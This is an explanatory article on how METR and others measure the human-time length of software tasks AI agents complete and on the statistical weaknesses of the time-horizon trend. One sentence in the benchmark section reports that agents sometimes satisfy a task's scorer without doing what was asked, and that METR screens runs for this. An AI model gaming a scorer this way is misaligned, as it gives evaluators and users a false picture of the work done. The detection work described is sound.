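# Measuring how long AI agents take on software tasks compared with human developers, and why task-time benchmarks go stale

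## Four things "how long" can mean

Researchers who compare AI systems with human software developers often report their results in hours and minutes. They give the same programming tasks to people and AI systems, time the people, and check which attempts succeed. The best-known figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates what AI models can do. An April 2026 profile of METR in The Indian Express described a chart that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study for signs that progress is speeding up or tapering off.

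In comparisons of AI agents and human developers, "an hour" can mean the time a person needs for a task, the time the AI system spends running, a level of difficulty, or the work time a developer saves. These figures can differ widely for the same bug, and readers regularly confuse them.

### The parts of a test

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A language model alone only takes in and produces text, so to fix a bug it needs other software to open and change a project's files, run the program and return the error messages. This software, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), passes the model's output to a command line and returns the printed result to the model. It repeats this until the model signals that the job is finished or a limit is reached. The harness also enforces the limits, which may apply to time or to tokens, the fragments of text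 that models take in and produce.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, treats an agent as a model plus a scaffold, so a score applies to the combination. Scaffolds, also called harnesses, vary, as do their limits. In a test described in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), models build web applications from short specifications and may use up to five hours or 1,000 turns for each. METR chooses a harness after trial runs on a small practice set, and only then moves to the larger set of tasks that counts toward its results, according to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

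A fixed set of such tasks is a task suite. Each task comes with instructions, a working environment and a scorer, the program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. *SWE-bench* (2023) presents a benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing models. Each model receives a codebase and the text of an issue, a problem that someone reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and the scorer runs real tests on the result.

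Some tasks produce a number instead of a pass or fail. If the task is to make a program faster, for example, the testers have to decide how much faster is fast enough. *Think Fast* (2026) describes both kinds in HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR suite of 189 tasks in 78 families. Most of the tasks are scored pass or fail, and the others have a threshold for success.

An agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task. The share of attempts that succeed is the success rate, or pass rate. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR later settled on six. Agents sometimes satisfy the scorer without doing what the task asked for. METR looks for these cases with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before the results go into the analysis.

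### One bug, four numbers

In an invented example, a skilled developer who is new to a project needs 4 hours to fix a bug in it. An agent given the same instructions runs for 12 minutes per attempt and fixes the bug in 4 of 10 attempts. A second developer, equally skilled and equally new to the project, uses the agent and finishes in 3 hours.

| Quantity | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
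| Human time | How long does a skilled person need for this task? | 4 hours |
| Running time | How long does the agent itself take, by the clock? | 12 minutes |
| Time horizon | How long, in human time, are the tasks that this agent completes half the time? | One task is not enough to tell |
| Time saved | How much less does a developer work on this task with AI than without it? | 1 hour |

Human time depends on the task and the kind of person who did it, not on the agent. METR gets most of its human times by paying professionals, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks while being timed. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks of the task.

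Running time matters to whoever is waiting for the result. The agent in the example is twenty times as fast as the developer, but six out of ten of its 12-minute runs produce nothing usable. Ten runs take 2 hours and yield four working fixes, or one for every 30 minutes. That figure is useful only if a person or program can tell which fixes work. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company that serves the model and with the agent's set-up. It says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

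The success rate of 4 in 10 on one bug is not enough to calculate a time horizon, which requires success rates on many tasks, short and long. Agents generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which a curve fitted to the results crosses 50%. Suppose the agent in the example succeeds in 7 of 10 runs on tasks that take people one hour, and in 4 of 10 on tasks that take them four hours, such as the bug. Its time horizon is then about two and a half hours. The 12 minutes the agent spends on each attempt do not affect this figure. An agent with the same success rates that needed 12 hours per attempt would have the same time horizon, provided that the harness let it run that long.

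Time saved is how much less time the developer spends working, and it is the figure an employer would usually care about. The developer in the example saves only 1 hour, rather than 4 hours less 12 minutes, because using an agent takes work. A January note from METR (2026) lists what a researcher would have to record: the time a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Checking alone can take a while when the agent fails more often than it succeeds. The saving can even be negative. Malo and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down.

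There is no fixed rate for converting a time horizon into time saved. One reason, according to the METR note, is that an agent with twice the time horizon may need human help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complex, so each one takes a person longer to sort out.

### What a four-hour time horizon does not mean

Suppose METR measures a 50% time horizon of 4 hours for some agent. In a January 2026 note, METR defines the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The agent might well finish a task that takes a human expert 4 hours in 15 minutes. The most common misreading, which METR explicitly rejects, is that the agent can work on its own for 4 hours. The Indian Express wrote that people interested in agents really wanted to know "how long they could work before getting stuck", though a few lines later it correctly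 described how METR logs the human expert's time.

A long run also does not prove that an agent is capable. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs of a version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and in 12 of them the agent kept repeating actions that did not work. An agent can continue like this until the harness stops it.

Many small jobs also don't add up to a long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

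An agent that fails half its attempts at 4-hour tasks can't take over just any 4 hours of a developer's day. The 4 hours are also how long the task takes a person with little or no background in the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A developer who has spent years on the same code may do the same job much faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, also points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. Goals can shift along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check.

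Both mistakes have turned up in public debate. After the time-horizon paper appeared in March 2025, many readers took it as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the paper covered only tidy, isolated technical and reasoning tasks. In May 2026, METR published a measurement of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which caused alarm on social media. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covered software tasks at 50% success. He argued that it did not show the model could do most of what people can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. Marcus and METR agree on what the measure covers, and METR itself expects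 time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

### Why researchers began timing people

For years, AI developers and testers reported progress as test scores, but a pass rate has no unit. If an agent solves 60% of the tasks in one benchmark and 30% in another, a reader learns little about how much harder the second is, because both rates depend on which tasks the benchmarks' builders chose. Kwa and colleagues add that builders often pick tasks because current models fail at them, which biases any comparison with people.

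A benchmark is saturated when the best agents solve nearly all of its tasks, so its scores no longer distinguish them. *SWE-bench* opened in 2023 by arguing that existing benchmarks were saturated. The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, but its scores don't continue the old series, which, as Second Thoughts put it, leaves nothing on which to draw a long-term trend line. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have scored zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2025, and all the later models would have got full marks on one easy enough for GPT-2.

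Hours exist outside any benchmark, and tasks of very different kinds can share the scale. Kwa and colleagues list some of theirs:

- picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds)
- repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes)
- writing a program that converts data between two formats, with only examples to show the rules (56 minutes)
- speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, with custom code for graphics chips (8 hours)

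When tasks have human times attached, results from different suites can go into one chart. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing to express AI capabilities in terms of human time.

The scale rests on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. This held well on average within METR's suite, but it does not hold everywhere. Second Thoughts mentions visual puzzles that a person could often solve in a few minutes but that the models of early 2025 almost never could. Measuring tasks in hours therefore makes results comparable across suites of broadly similar work, but much less so between, say, programming and vision.

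Researchers developed this way of measuring in a few steps. In 2023, SWE-bench took 2,294 problems from 12 working Python software projects and reported pass rates. RE-Bench followed in 2024 with seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, each with a human time of eight hours. In 2025, HCAST included a human time for every task, and the METR paper turned such data into time horizons. The METR paper used 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, the seven from RE-Bench and 66 very short ones.

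METR has revised that suite twice. TH1 came out in March 2025, the larger TH1.1 in January 2026, and TH2 in November 2026. That same month, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Other organisations now measure tasks by human time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's internal research tasks by how many hours each would take a human. On tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Those hours are estimates of human time, so they do not show how long the agents ran or how much time OpenAI's researchers saved.

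## How long people take: timing the human comparison

METR's human times, unlike OpenAI's, come mostly from timed runs. Most of the timings for longer tasks come from the work on HCAST, which David Rein and colleagues described in a 2025 paper.

An error in the human times causes an error in the time horizon. If METR's four-hour tasks really took people two hours, an agent that solved half of them would have a time horizon of two hours rather than four.

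### Recruiting, paying and timing the baseliners

Kwa and colleagues describe the baseliners as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, according to the HCAST paper, which Witkin cites in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method. Witkin counts 140 people and 563 attempts, or about four per person.

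The baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for quick and successful work. Everyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. A second bonus, twice as large, went to whoever finished fastest. For someone on $80 an hour and a task with an average of four hours, the two bonuses would be $160 and $320.

Baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the agents and tried to reach the same target score. METR reviewed recordings of their screens and audio by hand to catch cheating, and threw out runs with problems, such as unauthorized use of AI tools.

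People had eight hours to get the best score they could on each of the seven research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, so Kwa and colleagues at METR never measured how long these tasks take. They set the human time for each task at eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

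METR needed a more precise way to time the 66 shortest tasks, because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every run, which is too much for a task that takes less than two seconds. METR's own employees did these tasks in a web application built for this, which stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. METR collected three or four timings for each task.

The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 human runs totaling 2,529 hours. HCAST and RE-Bench account for 558 of the runs, of which 286 succeeded. The very short tasks account for another 249, of which 236 succeeded. METR had at least one human run for 148 tasks. Its researchers estimated the time for the remaining 21, which all come from HCAST and make up about an eighth of the suite.

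METR staff also watched 50 of the recordings to see how the baseliners used their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port, even though METR had designed the tasks to need little background.

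### Turning several runs into one number

Suppose METR had timed the invented bug from the previous section. Three baseliners fix it, in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and a fourth gives up after 6 hours. METR drops the failed run and takes the geometric mean of the other three times, which is the cube root of their product. The product is 64, so the bug's human time is 4 hours. The ordinary average would be 4 hours and 40 minutes.

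The geometric mean suits these data because someone who takes twice the typical time is roughly as common as someone who takes half of it. In an ordinary average, the slow run raises the result much more than the fast run lowers it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. The choice has a moderate effect, with METR putting the ordinary averages about 25% higher.

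Three runs still leave the 4-hour estimate very uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated how far individual timings stray from a task's true length, using tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single runs fell within a factor of three of the true length, which METR approximated by the geometric mean. Averaging reduces the error, but under METR's model the mean of three runs still falls within a factor of only about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time, so the bug's true length could easily be 2¼ hours or 7.

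### Outside contractors and the people who know the code

The baseliners came to each task as outsiders. To see how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. The repository's maintainers, the people who look after the code, had already solved them as part of their normal work. METR then gave the same issues to baseliners and obtained times from both groups on four pieces of work.

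| Piece of work | Maintainer | Outside baseliner | Baseliner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a plotting step that could not find a file or folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Changing the weights in a statistical resampling step | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| One half of an issue that contained two jobs | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Writing simple comments in ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

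Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's code. A score of 1 meant they could accept the code as it stood, 0.75 meant it had trivial flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first. The baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and one baseliner had not produced acceptable code after 113 minutes.

Baseliners spent much of the extra time learning. Some did not know the repository's tools or had to look up statistical methods they had half forgotten. The three models METR tested on the same issues, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

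When Kwa and colleagues used the contractors' times as the human time, the agents' results roughly matched those on the rest of METR's suite. With the maintainers' times, the agents did worse than expected. The clearest case is the task with ten files of comments, which took a maintainer less than five minutes but takes an outsider an hour and a half. The agents failed in all of about 30 runs, which is unsurprising given the outsider's time but would be strange for a five-minute task.

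At the ratios in this experiment, work that takes a newcomer four hours would take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. Four jobs in one repository are far too few to generalize from, and the gap is probably smaller on HCAST, whose tasks depend much less on knowing a particular project.

Skill matters as well as familiarity. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners.

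### What happens to failed runs

Roughly half of the human runs on HCAST and RE-Bench failed, and METR dropped them from the human times for two reasons. Estimating how people's chance of success grows with the time they spend would have taken many more runs than METR could collect. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to agents: they lacked the expertise for the task, were interrupted or got bored. The pay scheme made this worse, since a baseliner who expected to fail could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task.

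Dropping the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because slow people are more likely to run out of time or patience. If the fourth baseliner in the bug example had succeeded after 10 hours, the geometric mean would be about 5 hours instead of 4. Kwa and colleagues accept that this bias leads them to underrate the agents. They expect it to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. Since only the newer agents solve many long tasks, the paper may also understate how fast agents are improving.

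Survival analysis is one possible remedy. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because they know only that those patients will live longer than the study lasted. Similarly, when a baseliner gives up after six hours, researchers know only that the task would have taken that person longer. METR expects that using survival analysis would lengthen its human times.

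A more radical approach is to judge people by the same rule as agents. Kwa and colleagues did this and found a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so one would expect a figure close to eight hours. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low and attribute it to the baseliners' incentives.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, treats the baseliners' failures as a true measure of their ability. It measures the longest task length at which an agent is still more reliable than the baseliners. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% time horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The faster figure depends on the human failure rates, which are a poor guide to what skilled developers can do if many people gave up because another task would pay better.

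### Estimates in place of timings

In Kwa and colleagues' study, when everyone failed a task or nobody tried it, a METR researcher or the task's creator estimated the human time from information such as looser trial runs and the times of similar tasks.

METR checked the accuracy of task-length estimates that were written down before baseliners successfully completed the tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. For a 4-hour estimate, that range is 1 to 16 hours, which is somewhat wider than the range from a single timed run.

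Random errors of this kind partly cancel out over a large suite, but consistent errors in one direction do not, and METR's estimates are concentrated among the long tasks. In January, METR (2026) released TH1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But most of the longer tasks have no baselines, as Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out to a colleague. If the researchers consistently misjudge how long these tasks take, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

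SWE-bench Verified gives an idea of how large such an effect can be. In this filtered version of SWE-bench, annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues used these estimates to calculate time horizons and found that the horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

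The estimates are probably part of the reason. METR's contractors took longer on the easiest problems than the annotators had expected, while the estimates for harder problems were less far off. This kind of error can make the time horizon appear to grow faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that an early agent can solve only easy problems and an agent released a year later can also solve hard ones. The annotators estimate 10 minutes for the easy problems and 4 hours for the hard ones. Contractors also take 4 hours on the hard ones but need 40 minutes for the easy ones. For the same two agents, the time horizon grows from 10 minutes to 4 hours by the annotators' estimates, doubling every 80 days, but from 40 minutes to 4 hours by the contractors' times, doubling every 141 days.

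Supporters of METR's trend cite similar growth on other benchmarks as evidence for it. Witkin replied on Transformer that many of the human times in those benchmarks are annotators' guesses, which weakens the argument because the same kinds of error could affect all the benchmarks.

Random errors can also distort the longest task times. When the recorded times are very noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates. METR therefore thinks that most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded, and that the time horizons of the best agents are too high as a result. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent time horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also ran a simulation that added more noise to the human times, then extrapolated backwards to estimate the result with no noise. This reduced the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, by 25 to 40%,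 though METR warns against relying on the exact figures.

METR dropped the failed runs, which may make its recorded times for long tasks too short, while noise may make them too long. METR's data are not yet enough to tell which error is larger.

### A reanalysis of the human times

METR's standard analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped this assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a November post on LessWrong. The reanalysis accounted for the small number of runs per task, failed attempts, and tasks whose human times were only estimated, and carried this uncertainty through to the time horizons and doubling times. ErnestScribbler notes that AI wrote practically all of the code.

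| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty of the human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Time horizons rise by 28 to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Time horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. They are stable because many errors affect old and new agents alike. If one agent has a time horizon of 1 hour and its successor a year later has 4 hours, the time horizon has doubled twice, and multiplying both figures by 2.3 doesn't change that. The individual time horizons are much less certain. With an error of the same factor, a measured 4 hours could be 1 hour and 45 minutes, or more than 9 hours.

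The 28 to 47% range also provides an estimate of the bias that Kwa and colleagues had described only in words. The bias is large enough to offset much of the reduction that METR's noise simulation suggested for Claude Opus 4.6, but the two calculations rest on different assumptions, so their results can't simply be added together.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the times for hard tasks would come from faster people than the times for easy tasks, and a job that takes a typical baseliner eight hours might appear in the data as four. That would shorten the time horizons of the newest agents, which depend on the hard tasks, without affecting those of older agents, so progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data needed to check this.

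METR had argued in January that even an error that varies with task length would not change the long-run doubling time much, because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. That is about 13 doublings, so a bias that halved the estimated lengths of the longest tasks relative to the shortest would hide only one of them. The argument is much weaker for short periods. In a year with three measured doublings, a hidden fourth would change the estimated doubling time considerably, so Cunningham's point about the long tasks is serious.

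### A small sample from METR's own circle

Witkin considers the human times the weakest part of METR's work. He calculates that the 286 successful runs average about three per HCAST task, and many of them are by the same people. Nearly all of these people come from one professional network. He argues that such a group cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone people in general, and he calls the practice unscientific.

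If METR's contacts are consistently faster than the average engineer, all of its human times are too short by a similar factor, which shifts every time horizon but leaves the trend unchanged. The small number of runs per task adds random error. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this error by multiplying each task's length by a random factor drawn from the spread of the baseline times, and METR reports that it had little effect on the results. The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler supports this finding. Witkin's objection does apply when a 4-hour time horizon is taken to describe software engineers in general, because the human times come from the kind of professional METR knows how to hire.

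Witkin also finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour when the aim is to measure how quickly they work. The bonuses do reward speed. The baseliner on $80 an hour earns another $80 by taking an extra hour on the four-hour task, but may lose the $320 bonus for the fastest run. The hourly rate is the stronger incentive for someone with no hope of being the fastest. The recordings would presumably reveal anyone who sat idle for an hour, but not someone who worked a little more slowly than necessary.

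### Whether longer tasks are harder

Better sampling would not answer the more basic objection that the time people need for a task is not the same as its difficulty. Marcus mentions that in 2025 he and Ernest Davis had already criticised how the measurement was conceived. Copying a thousand addresses from one list to another takes most of a day but hardly any skill, while a specialist may need only a minute to spot a mistake that most programmers would never find. People also need time to read and type, which a language model does far faster.

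The time horizon only requires human time to track difficulty on average. Kwa and colleagues tested how well it does so in METR's suite by comparing each task's human time, on a logarithmic scale, with the agents' average success rate. Human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rate, so you can make a good guess at how often agents will solve a task just from how long it takes people.

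Individual tasks can fall far from the average relationship between human time and agent success. Two kinds of task that were among the hardest for agents relative to their length required the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function when every test of a guess carried a penalty. That relationship can also be missing across a whole benchmark. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with their real prices, which should roughly reflect how many hours each job takes an engineer. Yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and success rate. Writing for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors says they still don't know why. METR now calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models.

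In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) measured how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. He estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise nearly evenly over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes.

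An agent whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. METR's recordings suggest one possible reason. If people spend up to three quarters of a 10-minute task reading the instructions and working out how to submit, the time they take depends only partly on how hard the work is.

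## The time horizon: turning success rates into hours

A time horizon is based on how long each task takes humans and how often an agent succeeds at it. An agent's success curve is a smooth, downward-sloping line through its results on a chart of success rate against human time.

An agent's q-horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its success curve falls to probability q. This definition comes from a study of METR's data by Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, but it also reports the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

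### From success rates to a curve

No suite has enough tasks of every length to show the whole curve directly. METR's TH1.1 has 228 tasks for a range from about one second to 30 hours. METR therefore assumes a shape for the curve and fits it to each agent's results:

logit(p) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the task's human time in minutes. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The logit is 0 at a 50% success rate, where the odds are even, and about 1.4 at 80%, where the odds are 4 to 1. The number α is the agent's logit on one-minute tasks, and β is how far the logit drops each time the human time doubles.

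At the 50% horizon, the left side is 0, so β · log₂(t) = α and t = 2^(α/β). For an invented agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, α/β is 7, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, a little over two hours. For any other success rate q, the horizon is 2^((α − logit(q))/β) minutes.

| Human time of the task | Logit | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.2 | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
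| 64 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | −0.6 | 35% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | −1.8 | 14% |

The agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at 128 minutes. It solves about six in seven of the 16-minute tasks and about one in seven of the 17-hour tasks.

METR fits α and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable. This method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of success on a task and the agent fails, the penalty is about seven and a half times as large as for a failure on a task with a predicted 60% chance. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore change the whole curve.

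### Weights and error bars

METR's tasks come in about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, rather than 16. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry found that dropping the weights changed time horizons by less than 10%.

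METR's tasks are a sample of the many it could have written, and other tasks would have given a different time horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a bootstrap. They draw task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then draw tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way, and refit the curve. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons form the confidence interval.

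The bootstrap draws whole families and tasks because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an agent either passed every run of a task or failed every run. If the runs were independent, the fitted curves would predict about 60%. Eight runs on one task therefore give much less information about an agent than single runs on eight different tasks.

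The intervals are wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in January that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes people 66 hours. The upper end comes from artificial suites that happen to contain few tasks the model fails, so the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data.

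### From time horizons to a doubling time

Estimating the doubling time requires a second fit. Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against the date the developer announced the model, then fit a straight line by least squares. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year. Their slope was about 1.76, or one doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

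That interval extends only about 19% either way, while a single model's time horizon is typically uncertain by a factor of two. The interval is narrower because the models share most of their errors, which move the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

An error shared by all the time horizons also has a limited effect on forecasts. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the trend would reach any given length one doubling later, or about seven months. If every horizon were ten times too long, the delay would be a little under two years. Kwa considers the slope, and the date when the trend reaches a month of work, more important than the exact figure for any model.

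The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. In January, METR compared its old task suite (TH1) with its new one (TH1.1). With all models since 2019, both suites gave a doubling time of about 196 days. With only the models since 2023, TH1 gave 165 days and TH1.1 gave 131. Any quoted doubling time should therefore come with its period and suite.

A straight line on this chart is also only one possible description of the growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of trend to the TH1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and described past growth similarly, but their forecasts were very different. The data show that time horizons have grown rapidly so far, but not whether they will keep growing at a constant rate.

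### Where the curve fits badly

The success curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end can distort it at the other. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. But METR put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks and these failures lowered the whole curve.

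Barry found an odder case in the results of Claude Opus 4.6. When he edited them so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were better than the real ones. In the real data, the model fails some very easy tasks. A steep curve would make those failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is shallow and reaches 50% at a longer task length. There are too few long tasks, and none above 30 hours, to correct this.

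Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation made the curves even shallower. The software included regularization, a penalty on large parameter values that keeps a model from fitting random quirks in the data, and this penalty pulled β towards zero. In an invented example, an agent solves 80% of two-hour tasks and the suite contains few longer ones. With β at 0.6, the agent's curve reaches 50% at about 10 hours. With the same results and β at 0.55, it reaches 50% at about 11½ hours.

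METR's fix reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. For the weakest models, the error had generally made horizons too short. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues had checked that regularization made little difference to the growth trend. By 2026, the best agents solved so much of the suite that their individual horizon estimates depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

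Barry then tried alternatives to METR's curve. One version capped the success rate at 99.5%, since even people sometimes fail at trivial tasks. Others used curves that fall more gently at the ends, or a rolling average with no formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest reasonable estimate was about one and a half times the lowest. Most alternatives gave recent models shorter 50% horizons than METR's curve, by up to 35%, but the estimates generally stayed within the published confidence intervals.

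To compare the curve shapes, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to an agent's results on the other families, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The best model used the same slope, β, for all agents and let only α vary. Fitting a separate slope for each agent apparently adds more noise than information. With the shared slope, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours instead of 12.

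Part of the disagreement between curves may come from noise in the human times. Barry applied a rough correction for that noise to four curves: the standard one, the capped one, the shared-slope version and one from survival analysis. All four then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. About 15% of TH1.1 is publicly available, and Barry recalculated the time horizons without those tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the five research-engineering tasks taken from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model is generally strong at this kind of optimisation work. Barry attributes the drop to the large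 effect that a few tasks can have on the result, and he regards task selection as the main source of uncertainty.

The small task suite is also one reason METR has kept its simple curve. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but there are too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. He also wanted a method that outsiders could easily understand and that runs quickly, since reproducing the analysis takes about 300,000 fits.

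### Learning difficulty from the agents' results

METR's formula treats the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of a task. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with item-response theory, a set of statistical methods best known from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate how hard a question is from which pupils answer it correctly, without relying on an expert's opinion. A question's difficulty depends on how able those pupils are, and their ability is in turn judged by the difficulty of the questions they get right, so the method estimates both at once, on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty.

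Nguyen and Fithian treat the AI systems as the pupils and METR's tasks as the questions. Their formula replaces log₂(t) with f(log₂(t)), where f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and the only requirement is that it never falls. All the AI systems share the same f, so every result helps to determine its shape. Barry had also tried splines, but he fitted a separate one for each AI system, and they predicted less well than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model also allows a task to be easier or harder than its length suggests, and allows these deviations to be correlated within a family of tasks.

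A small improvement can greatly increase the time horizon where the conversion curve is nearly flat, between 2 and 30 minutes. If one agent solves 50% of 4-minute tasks and 47% of 15-minute tasks, and its successor solves 53% and 50%, the time horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes even though each success rate rises by only three percentage points. For the agent with β = 0.6 in the table, a fourfold increase in time horizon with the same slope would raise the success rate on two-hour tasks from 50% to 77%. The same proportional increase in time horizon can therefore reflect either a small or a large gain in capability.

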